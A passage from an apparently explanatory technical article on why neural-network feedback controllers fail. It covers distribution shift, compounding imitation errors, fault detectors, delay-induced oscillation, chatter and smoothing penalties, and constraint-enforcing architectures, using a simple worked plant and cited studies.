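A large disturbance can push the plant outside the training data in one step, and a smaller one can do so if it lasts. Suppose a disturbance adds 0.3 to x at every step, starting from x = 0. Under the full −3 law, x would rise to 1.5 and stay there. The network with an outer slope of −0.5 gives the same commands until x passes 1 on the fifth step. After that, its response is too weak, and x keeps growing as long as the disturbance continues.

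Changes in the plant can have the same effect without any disturbance. If the actuator loses 70% of its strength, each unit of command moves x by 0.03 instead of 0.1, and x grows by 1% per step under the −3 law. A deviation of 0.5 then reaches 1 after 70 steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts slow changes, such as crops growing around a farm robot, with sudden ones, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and recommends monitoring over several timescales to catch both.

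A faulty sensor can give the network an unfamiliar input while the plant is still in a familiar state. Suppose a misplaced decimal point makes the sensor report ten times the true value. When x is 0.5, the network with an outer slope of +1 receives 5 and commands +1, which pushes x the wrong way. The next values of x are 0.65, 0.97 and 1.63, so the plant leaves its safe range in three steps. With several sensors, the combination of readings can be unfamiliar even if each one is normal by itself. For example, zero airspeed is normal on the ground but not at 3,000 metres.

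Differences between a simulator and the real plant can create any of these conditions. If the simulator includes steady pushes of at most 0.1 per step, the −3 law keeps x within 0.5 of zero throughout training. The first real push of 0.3 then takes the plant to states the simulator never produced. Engineers can widen the data by varying the simulator's disturbances and coefficients during training, but they have to guess the right range.

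### When the network's own errors lead out

Even without disturbances or faults, the errors of a network trained to imitate an expert can move the plant into states the expert never visited. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof of exponential growth for stable plants, described earlier, rests on several assumptions.

The expert is deterministic, and its commands change smoothly with the state. Stability means that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. The learner has recordings of the expert but doesn't know the plant's equations, and it can't try commands on the plant or ask the expert for more information. The resulting network must compute its command from the current state alone. The command must change smoothly with the state, and any randomness in it must be the same in every state.

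Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve on the states the expert visits; ε shrinks as recordings accumulate. The theorem shows that, for a network of this kind, the family contains at least one plant where the error in operation reaches a constant times 1.05^H × ε over H steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the network's commands can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. More recordings help little, because halving ε delays a given error by only about 14 steps.

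The proof's two indistinguishable plants show where the growth comes from. The state consists of two numbers, p and q. With one choice of the constants, the first plant obeys

next p = 1.2p + 0.3q + first command

next q = −0.3p + 0.6q + second command

Without commands, p would grow by 20% a step if q didn't counteract the growth. The expert's first command is −1.2p − 0.3q, which cancels both terms in the equation for p. Because p is always zero in the relevant recordings, they show the −0.3q term but not the −1.2p term. A network that copies the recorded commands therefore cancels q's effect without adding the −1.2p term that should replace it.

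The network still responds to p in some way. If the slope of that response is a, each step multiplies p by 1.2 + a on the first plant and by −0.95 + a on the second. These multipliers are always 2.15 apart, but the stable range, from −1 to 1, is only 2 wide, so p grows on at least one plant whatever the value of a. The best compromise, a = −0.125, gives multipliers of 1.075 and −1.075. The small initial error in p comes from another region of the state space, where the recordings can't fully determine the curve that the expert's commands follow.

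If the plant may be unstable without control, the multiplier is larger and can be 2^H after H steps, or 1,024 after ten. No method that learns only from the recordings avoids this multiplier on every such plant, even if the network has memory, gives random commands or changes its commands abruptly.

The proof for unstable plants, however, requires a state with many dimensions, so it doesn't cover the small plant. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the state is a single number, x. The learner doesn't know whether the plant multiplies x by ρ or by −ρ, where ρ is above 1, and the plant then adds the command. No fixed slope works in both cases. But a controller that sends −ρx at one step and ρx at the next always brings x to zero, because one of the two commands exactly cancels the plant's multiplication of x. This strategy would be alarming on a real machine, because a wrong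 first guess more than doubles the deviation.

### Adding recoveries to the data

The recordings lack the expert's response to mistakes, so one remedy is to record that response. In an algorithm called DAgger, engineers run the partly trained network, ask the expert what it would have done in each state the network reached, and retrain the network on the answers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes missing coverage from a poor fit to the recordings, and DAgger addresses missing coverage. Its drawback on a safety-critical plant is that a network that still performs poorly has to control the plant while engineers collect the data.

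*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this back-and-forth is unnecessary if the expert stabilises the plant and both respond smoothly. Instead, the expert stays in control while random noise is added to each command on its way to the plant, and the recording keeps the command the expert intended. In the two-plant example, the noise would move p away from zero and reveal the missing response.

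The noise also shifts the average path of a nonlinear plant, so Zhang and colleagues leave it out of some recordings. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods, including DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse than noise, partly because they relied on runs by poorly trained networks.

Corrective data can be dangerous to collect. With the −3 law on the small plant, command noise of up to 2 keeps x within 1, while noise of up to 5 lets it reach 2.5. Only the larger noise produces examples of recovery from 2.5, but it could damage the equipment. Engineers would have to collect those examples in a simulator, which brings back the simulator gap.

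### Committing to several commands

Another remedy is action chunking, in which the network outputs a sequence of commands and the plant carries out several of them before the network receives the state again. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the error in operation stays within a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the run. The required length is modest, but the plant has to carry out the whole chunk, so predicting eight commands and using only the first does not provide this guarantee.

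The proof requires a plant that is stable without feedback. Many robot arms meet this condition because a conventional controller underneath the network tracks the positions the network outputs. The small plant does not meet it, because deviations grow by 10% a step without feedback. If the network outputs eight commands at a time, an unexpected deviation of 0.5 grows past 1 before the network next receives the state.

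Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues dispute part of this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026). They suspected that much of chunking's benefit comes from using older observations, made before the errors had time to build up. To test this, they trained networks on human demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks and compared networks that use chunking with networks that choose a new command at every step from an observation several steps old.

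| Simulated tasks | One command from the latest observation | Chunks of commands | One command from an older observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, a set of 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Tool Hang, a precise assembly task | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

The delayed networks therefore account for the whole benefit on Libero-90 but only about half on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to averaging, because a chunking network learns to predict each command from observations of several ages. When they ran such a network with a randomly chosen delay at each step, its success rate on Tool Hang was 71.8%.

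Their theory also supports the delay explanation. For plants that don't enlarge deviations on their own, they prove that the multiplier over H steps can reach the order of 2^H when the network uses the latest state, but is at most of the order of (k + 1)^(H/k) with chunks or delays of k steps. For H = 20 and k = 10, these expressions equal about a million and 121, respectively. The improvement depends on the network predicting the expert's later commands accurately from the older state, which is unrealistic if gusts or other disturbances arrive in between.

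In this comparison, some of the gain from chunks and delays comes from reproducing the human demonstrators' pauses. The demonstrators often pause, for example when gripping a drawer handle, and a network that receives only the present state can't determine how long the pause has lasted. Demonstrations from an automatic expert that always responds to the present state wouldn't produce this part of the gain.

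*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) adds higher-order information about the expert's commands to the training and leaves the network's timing unchanged. Its bound on the deviation is the network's error on the expert's path multiplied by a gain that grows exponentially with time. The extra training reduces the error, but the exponential gain remains, so the method delays large deviations without removing their cause.

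### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No remedy covers every way inputs can fall outside the training data, so engineers also try to detect such inputs while the controller runs. The simplest method is a range check on each measurement, like the valid input region described earlier. It needs almost no computing time, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of readings that are each normal on their own.

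Other methods estimate how common a whole set of readings was in training, or how far it lies from the average after accounting for the usual correlations between readings. Engineers can also train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. The two networks from the earlier example give identical commands up to x = 1, but their commands differ by 0.15 at x = 1.1 and by 1.5 at x = 2. This method misses the error if every network in the ensemble continues with the same wrong slope, because their outputs then agree.

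*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and several walking robots. The main comparison uses four faults: noisy sensors, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a faulty time step as more unusual than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

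| Detector | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Density estimate | How rare the state was in training | 0.715 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state, allowing for correlations | 0.827 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among several predictions of the next state | 0.864 |
| PEDM | Error of an ensemble's best prediction of the next state | 0.917 |
| ACTI | How unusual the step from one state to the next is, given the command | 0.958 |

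ACTI, the new method in the comparison, had the fewest false positives. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the faulty time steps, it flagged 12.8% of the clean ones. A satellite controller that acts once a second would get seven or eight false flags a minute, probably in clusters because ACTI averages its score over 20 steps. An engineer can't set this threshold without examples of the faults. The usual alternative is a threshold that 5% of clean scores exceed, which leaves the miss rate unknown.

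ACTI combines a model that predicts the next state with one that infers the previous state. A version that predicts only the next state detected faults sooner and did about as well overall, and Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version.

Predicting the next state reveals some faults that a range check can't. If the small plant's sensor sticks at 0.5, the network commands −1.5 and a correct model predicts a reading of 0.4. The sensor reports 0.5 again, and the difference reveals the fault. Neither check detects a sensor stuck at zero, because the network then commands zero and the model predicts zero.

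A prediction check can also miss the runaway in the two-network example. The plant obeys the same equation at x = 6 as at x = 0.6, so a model with the right coefficients predicts every step correctly while x diverges. The range check catches this case immediately. Mittag and colleagues found no benefit from adding a measure of unfamiliar states and commands to ACTI, but none of their four main faults was a runaway of this type. An engineer facing different hazards might well need both checks.

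The experiments also tested the controller under easier conditions than it would face in operation. The three sensor faults were introduced by editing recorded runs, so the false readings never affected the controller's commands. Only the stuck actuator fault was applied while the controller was running. All the experiments took place in simulation, and none tested the effect of differences between the simulator and the real system.

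Older results may overstate detectors' performance even more. Detector scores often drift upwards during a normal run, so comparing late, faulty steps with early, clean ones counts the drift as fault detection. Mittag and colleagues compare each faulty step with the same moment in a matching clean run. In their earlier work, this change lowered one detector's measured performance from 0.90 to 0.54.

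### When the alarm comes too late

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. Averaging over 20 steps improved ACTI's score by 0.04 compared with single steps, but it also delays the response. An uncontrolled deviation on the small plant grows 6.7-fold in 20 steps, enough to take x from 0.15 to just past 1.

Robot-arm controllers that work from camera images and written instructions provide most of the recent evidence on the timing of failure alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that continues to learn during use. The monitor gave false alarms on 8 to 9% of successful simulated runs, and on 19 to 37% when several conditions changed together. On one set of long tasks, it raised an early alarm in 48% of failing runs, compared with 39% for a monitor that had stopped learning. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest time in which the task had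 ever succeeded, so even an early alarm may come after the failure has become irreversible.

Some monitors give hardly any warning. When something blocked the camera's view, the baseline scores in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) were between 0.585 and 0.666, not far above guessing. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares alarm times with when each failure began, as judged by an AI model. SAFE, an established monitor, was late on average in three of four settings, in one of them by 27% of the length of the run. The paper's new monitor was slightly early in all four.

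In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether an alarm could have helped in failed runs. They saved the simulator's state every few steps, then restarted the failed runs from each saved point and tried different responses. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of 66 failures had a point from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go if necessary and pulls back, raised the number to 34. For the other 32 failures, even a perfectly timed alarm would not have made success likely with these responses.

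Stopping and starting again was still possible, but false alarms could outweigh the benefit. Under the penalties that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. The calculation counts time and resets. A collision does far more harm than a reset, so a safety-critical plant could justify more false alarms, but an aircraft in flight can't stop and start again.

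How late an alarm can sound and still help therefore depends on the plant and on what can take over, such as a backup controller. On the small plant with commands of up to 10 in either direction, a backup using the −3 law can recover from any x below 10, so an alarm at x = 1 sounds well before recovery becomes impossible. If the actuator is limited to 0.8 in either direction, an alarm that sounds when x leaves the training range at 1 is too late, because the invariant set ends at 0.8.

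## Instability from small errors, steep responses and delay

A controller can also fail while every measurement lies well inside its training data. In that case, detectors of unfamiliar inputs give no warning. The controller fails because its command responds too steeply to the state or arrives too late, and an engineer can often tell which from a recording of the state and the commands.

### A small error that makes the target unstable

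Suppose a network copies u = −3x on the small plant, and its command is always within 0.05 of the correct value. Correct commands run from −3 to 3 over the safe range, so the error is less than 2% of the largest command, which most engineers would accept.

But suppose the network responds too weakly near zero, and commands −0.5x instead of −3x for x between −0.02 and 0.02. The error in this range is 2.5x, which reaches 0.05 in size only at the edges. Above the range the network commands −3x + 0.05, and below it −3x − 0.05.

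Inside the strip, each step multiplies x by 1.05, so zero is an unstable equilibrium. A deviation of 0.001 takes 62 steps to grow out of the strip. Above the strip, the plant follows next x = 0.8x + 0.005, so x settles at 0.025. If x starts below zero, it settles at −0.025. In a recording, a large deviation shrinks quickly and then stops just short of zero, while the command stays constant at −0.025 or 0.025.

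The same error limit also allows a slope that is far too steep. A network could command −23x for x between −0.0025 and 0.0025 and still stay within 0.05 of the correct command everywhere. The factor at zero is then −1.2, and x ends up jumping between 0.0028 and −0.0028 at every step. This steady oscillation is called a limit cycle. Limiting the error therefore does not restrict the slope over a short enough stretch of x, and the slope at the equilibrium determines local stability.

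### How far the error can push the state

The error limit does restrict how far x can end up from zero. Under the −3 law, as calculated earlier, a constant command error shifts the resting point by half its size. Errors that vary with the state or with time can do no worse. If E is the largest size the error can have, the size of x after one step is at most 0.8 times its old size plus 0.1E. Over many steps the starting value fades, which leaves x within

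0.1E/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5E

of zero. With E = 0.05 this bound comes to 0.025, exactly where the network with the weak strip settles, so that network is the worst case. A network that commands −0.5x everywhere escapes the bound because its error of 2.5x keeps growing with x.

Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, prove that if the network's largest error is small enough, any motion that starts close enough to the target ends up near it, at a distance at most proportional to that error. They assume that the plant is smooth near the target and that the ideal controller makes deviations from the target shrink exponentially.

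Applying the result is harder, because a test reveals the error only at the test points. The chance of underestimating the largest error by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of independent points, but it can fall very slowly when the state has many dimensions. Suppose the error is large only within 2% of the range of each dimension. With one dimension, there is a 13% chance that 100 uniformly random points all miss that region. With six dimensions, only about one point in 16 billion lands in it. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues therefore prefer to search for the largest error with an optimisation algorithm.

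An offset of 0.025 is harmless on the small plant if x stays within its limit when disturbances are included. Under the −3 law, a steady push of up to 0.1 per step takes x to 0.5, and the offset raises that to 0.525, still far from the limit of 1. If the limit were 0.51, the same offset would take x past it. A small offset also matters when its effect accumulates in another quantity. For example, an aircraft that holds its course half a degree off drifts almost nine metres sideways every kilometre.

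A steeper law reduces the offset. With a slope of −11, x goes to zero in one step when there is no error, and the bound falls from 0.5E to 0.1E. A designer might therefore prefer a steep network, and results from a simulator without delay would support that choice.

### Steep responses and late commands

Take u = −12x. Without delay, each step multiplies x by −0.1, so a deviation almost vanishes in two steps. Now suppose the command arrives one sample late, because the sensor, the network's computer or the actuator takes that long. The plant then obeys

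next x = 1.1x − 1.2 × (previous x)

If x is multiplied by the same number z at each step, then z must satisfy z² = 1.1z − 1.2. Both solutions are complex, so x oscillates. Both have magnitude √1.2, or about 1.095, so the oscillation grows by about 9.5% per step.

If x starts at 0.1 with no earlier command in transit, its successive peaks are 0.11, −0.15, 0.19 and −0.25. A full cycle takes about six steps, and x passes 1 at step 25. Each command would have been right if it had arrived one step earlier. An engineer who sees the swings and makes the network respond more strongly will make them grow faster.

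Longer delays leave less and less room. The table gives the gains g for which u = −gx keeps the loop asymptotically stable.

| Delay | Stable gains |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 21 |
| 1 sample | 1 to 10 |
| 2 samples | 1 to 5.9 |
| 3 samples | 1 to 4.1 |
| 4 samples | 1 to 3.05 |
| 5 samples | 1 to 2.4 |

The lower limit stays at 1 because the controller still has to outweigh the plant's own growth. The −3 law remains stable with up to four samples of delay. A one-sample delay even improves it, because deviations eventually shrink by 40% a step instead of 20%.

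A network's slope varies with x, so a deviation may stop growing before x reaches its limit. Suppose the slope is −12 between −0.1 and 0.1 and −3 outside that range, with one sample of delay. Small deviations grow and large ones shrink, so x keeps swinging to just under 0.15 on either side of zero. Without the delay, the same network brings x to zero.

### How accurate networks fared on a larger plant

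The weak strip is an invented example, and training might not produce such networks. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues looked for the problem on a simulated plant with 64 state variables and two commands. The plant is a version of Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, modified to be unstable without control.

They computed the best possible commands from randomly chosen starting states and trained networks to reproduce them. The training sets held 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of these optimal motions, and for each size they repeated the training ten times with new data and new initial weights. Every network had five hidden layers of 32 units. A separate test set contained 400 motions, or 66,060 data points.

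Standard networks learned either the commands or the lowest achievable future cost from each state, from which a computer can derive the command. Three other designs, QRnet, λ-QRnet and u-QRnet, started from a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) and used a network to correct it. An LQR is a linear control law that balances deviations against control effort on a linearised model of the plant. The two newer designs, λ-QRnet and u-QRnet, also subtract the network's output at the target, so that the target is always an equilibrium.

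The eigenvalue test checks local stability. An algorithm first finds the equilibrium nearest the target, since a standard network may have shifted the equilibrium away from it. The test then replaces the plant and network with their linear approximations at that equilibrium. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix show whether small deviations grow or shrink, as the factor per step did for the small plant. In continuous time, small deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

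The Monte Carlo test covered larger deviations. Each controller ran from the same 100 random starting states at the edge of the training region until the state settled or time ran out. Each controller's score was its largest final distance from the target, since a controller that fails from even one of these states is unreliable.

| Controller | Eigenvalue test | Monte Carlo test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | Stable only after training to high accuracy | Many failed, including some very accurate ones |
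| QRnet | All stable | All but two networks succeeded |
| λ-QRnet and u-QRnet | All stable | All succeeded |

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues report that a "surprisingly large" share of networks failed despite good test accuracy, but they give no count in the text. In one failed run, the state followed the optimal motion closely until about time 15 and then diverged, so a test that ended earlier would not have revealed the failure.

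Test accuracy was still useful for judging the performance of controllers that stabilised the plant. The more accurate ones came closer to the lowest possible cost and usually beat the linear law alone. A linear starting point therefore improved reliability without reducing performance. Local stability was not enough for this, because over a large region an alternative design with a locally stable target performed no better than a plain network and much worse than QRnet.

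Subtracting the network's output at the target doesn't constrain its slope there. On the small plant, a network added to −3x keeps the system stable near zero only if its slope at zero is between −18 and 2, and the correction that produces the weak strip has a slope of 2.5. The LQR designs passed the eigenvalue test because their linear part tolerates large changes in slope and training kept the correction modest.

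*Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2022) closed that gap with network designs whose slope at the target exactly matches the linear law's. Another approach is to train the network using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should decrease along every trajectory.

The 2022 experiments also included a simulated fixed-wing drone with 13 state variables and four controls. Most standard networks failed to bring it to its target from all 100 starting states, even after good training. Some had stable equilibria far from the target, an offset like the small plant's but large enough to matter, so the drone would hold the wrong altitude, course or attitude indefinitely.

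The designs with guaranteed local stability did clearly better, but they and the linear law still failed from some distant starting states. In one run that both controllers completed, the quantity to be minimized was 36% above the optimum with the linear law and less than 1% above it with one of the new networks. The simulations left out wind, and neither study tested measurement noise or delay. Both studies list these among the further tests a controller needs.

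### Why reinforcement learning produces chatter

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often switch their commands rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chatter. Chatter wears out actuators, heats motors and wastes power, even when the plant barely moves.

A common reason for a network's command to switch rapidly is that the reward doesn't penalise switching. Suppose the reward on the small plant depends only on keeping x between −1 and 1. A network that commands −3 whenever x is above zero and +3 whenever it is below will keep x within 0.3 of zero, but its command will change sign every one or two steps. It still receives the full reward, as does u = −3x.

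Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found that neural-network controllers can oscillate even on a simple problem with no noise or complicated physics. The network received the distance to a goal, and its command was added directly to the position, so the ideal command was the distance itself. The trained networks instead learned to act almost like a two-valued switch and oscillated around the goal. Mysore and colleagues suspect that networks adopt this aggressive behaviour early in training and that small improvements then can't get them out of it.

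They also found that networks chatter more when they can send commands much faster than the plant responds. This may be because faster chatter moves the plant less. In the small plant, if the command alternates between 10 and −10 at every step, x alternates between about 0.48 and −0.48. With steps a tenth as long, the same alternation moves x by less than 0.05, so a reward based on x hardly changes. Learning by imitation can also be harder at high command rates. In *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), three robot-control networks generally did worse when they learned from demonstrations at 60 commands a second than at 15.

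Noise adds to chatter on real hardware. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the command's rate of change into the network's slope times how fast the state changes, and the same slope times how fast the noise changes. A sensor error of 0.01 changes the command by 0.03 under the −3 law, but by 0.2 under a slope of −20. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) likewise attributes the oscillations to networks that are too sensitive to small changes in state.

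### Penalising abrupt commands

Mysore and colleagues' method, CAPS, adds two penalties to training. One penalises differences between the commands at successive states, and the other does the same for a state and a randomly chosen state nearby. Both act directly on the network, so engineers don't have to rewrite the reward.

The smoothness score is the average of the frequencies in a recorded command signal, with stronger frequencies given more weight, so a lower score means a smoother signal. The average score improved in all 16 combinations of four simulated tasks and four learning algorithms. The largest improvements were on a pendulum, where one algorithm's score fell from 43.9 to 5.9 (multiplied by 1,000, as are the quadrotor scores in the table below), but its reward was also somewhat lower.

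The researchers then flew a small quadrotor using networks trained in simulation to follow a pilot's commanded rotation rates. They compared these networks with a tuned PID controller and the best network from an earlier project, Neuroflight, which had relied on an elaborate reward to discourage oscillation.

| Controller in flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) | Smoothness score |
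|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Penalty on successive states only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Penalty on nearby states only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, with both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was almost 80% larger. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. CAPS also drew 40% less current than the PID controller, but the PID controller tracked much better. The more convincing advantage of CAPS over Neuroflight is repeatability, since all ten CAPS networks were fit to fly and most Neuroflight networks were not.

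An alternative is to filter the commands after training. Mysore and colleagues tested this on their simple problem, using filters that had worked well with a PID controller. Two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and another caused a complete loss of control. They attribute these failures to the network having learned to control a plant without a filter.

However, a filter adds lag, which can destabilise a linear law too. Suppose the output of a filter on the small plant is 95% of its previous output plus 5% of the new command. The −3 law then produces a slow oscillation that grows by about 2% a step. No other gain fixes this, because the plant's state grows too fast for such a slow filter.

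### What newer smoothing methods add

Later methods keep the penalty but differ in which commands they compare. Kwak and Hwang object that the plant may never reach nearby states that are chosen at random. Their method, ASAP, compares commands across states that can follow the same previous state. It also penalises changes in the command's rate of change, which allows the command to change steadily but discourages jerks.

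Ahn and colleagues drop the penalty on differences between commands at nearby states. They prove that penalising differences between successive commands also limits the average difference between commands at states that can lead to the same next state. If neighbouring states often lead to the same next states, this also makes the network less sensitive to noise. Their method, CATS, increases the penalty steadily from zero, so that the network learns the task before it learns to produce smooth commands.

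In simulation, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average across five tasks and two learning algorithms, without reducing average reward. On a four-legged walking task, one of the algorithms earned an average reward of 4,251 when the penalty was introduced gradually, compared with 2,572 when the full penalty applied from the beginning.

The comparison with other methods somewhat favours CATS, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and one competitor for these experiments but took the settings of the other four from the ASAP work. The result also seems to conflict with the quadrotor flights, where the penalty on successive states alone left the score almost seven times as high as both penalties did together. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may weaken when neighbouring states lead to different places.

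Noise remained a problem even for CATS. On a simulated hopping robot, its score (here without the multiplier of 1,000) was 0.26 with perfect measurements and 1.43 with the strongest noise, close to the 1.51 of an unsmoothed network with perfect measurements. Tests in a noise-free simulator can therefore greatly overstate how smooth a controller will be when its measurements are noisy. Simulations can also greatly overstate success rates. An unsmoothed robot-arm network came within five centimetres of its target in 88.5% of simulated attempts but only 2.8% of attempts on the real arm.

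Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. *Athena-WBC* (2026) reports that training a humanoid robot's controller without smoothing penalties in the reward improved its tracking of reference motions but raised a measure of command changes from 0.54 to 1.46. High-frequency activity increased on 4,309 of 4,319 test motions. Adding CAPS lowered the command-change measure only to 0.85.

On an unstable plant, too much smoothing is dangerous. Both kinds of penalty favour gentle slopes, but the small plant needs a slope steeper than −1 to be stable. A network that commands −0.5x produces smooth commands while x grows without bound. Engineers therefore need to repeat the stability tests after adding a smoothing penalty.

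### Reading the recording

Different causes can produce similar traces, so a recording can suggest what to test next but may not identify the cause. The tests below are meant for a simulator or a protected rig because some deliberately disturb the plant. They also assume fixed weights, because a network that keeps learning in operation can start an oscillation by changing the slope of its response.

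| Trace | Likely cause | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady offset: x and the command both stay constant, but x is off target | A constant command error, an outside push, or a slope that is too weak at the target | Start from both sides of the target. Two different resting points indicate a weak slope. If there is only one, give the network the target state as input: a wrong command shows a network error, and a correct one points to an outside push |
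| Limit cycle: x swings by a constant amount | A slope that is too steep near the target, often with delay, and a gentler one further out | Start inside and outside the swing. If both motions approach the same size, calculate the eigenvalues at the target with the delay included |
| Growing oscillation: each peak is larger than the last | A steep response combined with delay | Measure the delay from time stamps and compare the predicted growth with the recording. Then remove the delay in simulation, which should stop the growth |
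| Chatter: the command switches rapidly while x barely moves | A switch-like network, or a steep one that amplifies sensor noise | Run the loop in simulation without noise. If the chatter continues, the network has learned to switch; if it stops, noise is the cause |

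## Building constraints into the network and its training

An engineer who finds one of these failures in simulation can try to train the network to avoid it, or can design the architecture so that it cannot happen. A penalty term raises the training loss when the network violates a constraint, but the trained network may still violate it. The architecture is the formula that combines weights and measurements into a command, and a constraint built into that formula holds for any values of the weights.

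### What a penalty leaves behind

Suppose the recordings for the small plant come from a cautious operator who commands −0.5x, and the network consists of a single slope s. Plain copying gives s = −0.5, which is unstable. The engineer knows that s has to be below −1 and adds a penalty, so training minimises

(s + 0.5)² + λ(s + 1)²

where λ is the weight of the penalty, which applies only while s is above −1. The minimum lies at s = −(0.5 + λ)/(1 + λ). This gives a slope of −0.75 for λ = 1, −0.955 for λ = 10 and −0.995 for λ = 100. A heavier penalty brings the slope closer to the limit, but x still grows with every one of these networks.

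Penalising all slopes above −2 works better, since λ = 1 then gives a slope of −1.25. But this result depends on the recordings. If the operator had sent no commands, the same settings would give a slope of exactly −1, and deviations would never shrink.

To build the constraint in, the engineer can let the network learn a number w and compute the slope as −1 − 20σ(w), where σ is a function with values between 0 and 1, so that every value of w gives a slope in the stable range. Training on the cautious operator's recordings still moves the slope towards −1. If it stops at −1.01, a steady push of only 0.01 per step takes x to 10. The architecture guarantees only the constraint the engineer specified, which here was stability and not a limit on x. Restricting the slope to between −10 and −2 would leave a margin at both ends of the stable range.

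Penalties can also fail to prevent violations in larger networks, because training usually calculates them only at sampled states. A network can have zero penalty at those states and still break the constraint between them.

### Putting a bound on the violation

Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023), in *Failing with Grace*, keep the penalty but calculate it over whole regions. Their robot has a polygonal outline and moves and turns among walls. They divide its safe positions into small boxes, called cells. For each cell, they use the network and a known model of the robot to calculate a larger box that contains every position the robot could reach from that cell in one step. The penalty depends on how far these larger boxes extend into the walls.

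If the network's commands for the small plant lie between −0.5 and 0 throughout the cell from x = 0.9 to x = 1, the next x lies between 0.94 and 1.1, so the state can exceed its limit of 1 by at most 0.1. If retraining moves the commands to between −2 and −1, the next x lies between 0.79 and 1, and the penalty falls to zero.

When retraining can't remove the whole penalty, the remaining overlap shows where violations could happen and how large they could be. Smaller cells give tighter bounds but take longer to compute, so the algorithm splits only the cells whose next positions may be unsafe. For two of the three networks in the simulated experiment, it used about 7,000 and 5,500 cells, compared with at least 14,000 for a uniform grid.

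Vlantis and colleagues first trained the network to imitate 500 trajectories from a path planner, then ran 50 rounds of retraining and cell refinement. The area of possible next positions that lay outside the safe region shrank noticeably, but they don't report how many violations remained in operation.

The theorem by Vlantis and colleagues bounds the violation by a tolerance that the engineer chooses, but only for cells that the algorithm retains. The algorithm discards any cell that still exceeds the tolerance when it is too small to split, so an engineer has to check where the discarded cells are. The bound also covers only one step. On the small plant, a state that reaches 1.1 has left the cells, and the calculation doesn't show whether it comes back. Vlantis and colleagues leave violations over several steps to future work.

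### Output layers that enforce limits

An output layer can limit commands without a penalty term in training. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so a network that computes its command as u = 10 tanh(N(x)), where N(x) is the output of the earlier layers, can't command more than 10 in either direction.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, combine such a limit with the correct command at the equilibrium. If the limit is c, the target state is x\* and the plant needs the command u\* to stay there, their controller is

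u = c · tanh(N(x) − N(x\*) + artanh(u\*/c))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At the target, the two network terms cancel and the command is exactly u\*. For a hovering drone, u\* is the thrust that carries its weight. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods got this condition wrong, so the target wasn't an equilibrium and their convergence guarantees were unsound.

Layers can also enforce limits on the state, if the engineer trusts the plant model. On the small plant, let

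u = −11x + 10 tanh(N(x))

The first term cancels the 1.1x in the plant's equation, which leaves next x = tanh(N(x)). Even with random weights, x stays between −1 and 1. But at x = 1 this formula can produce a command of −21. If the actuator stops at 10, the layer has to output a command that is both safe and within the actuator's range. If the actuator stops at 0.8, no such command exists once x is above about 0.98, so the designer has to use the invariant set, from −0.8 to 0.8, as the limit instead.

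The cancellation is only as accurate as the model. If x actually grows by 20% a step, the next x is 0.1x + tanh(N(x)), which can reach 1.1. Training also becomes harder near the limits, where tanh is almost flat and a change in the weights barely changes the command. A safety filter serves a similar purpose as a separate component and works with networks that someone else has already trained.

### Networks that respond in one direction

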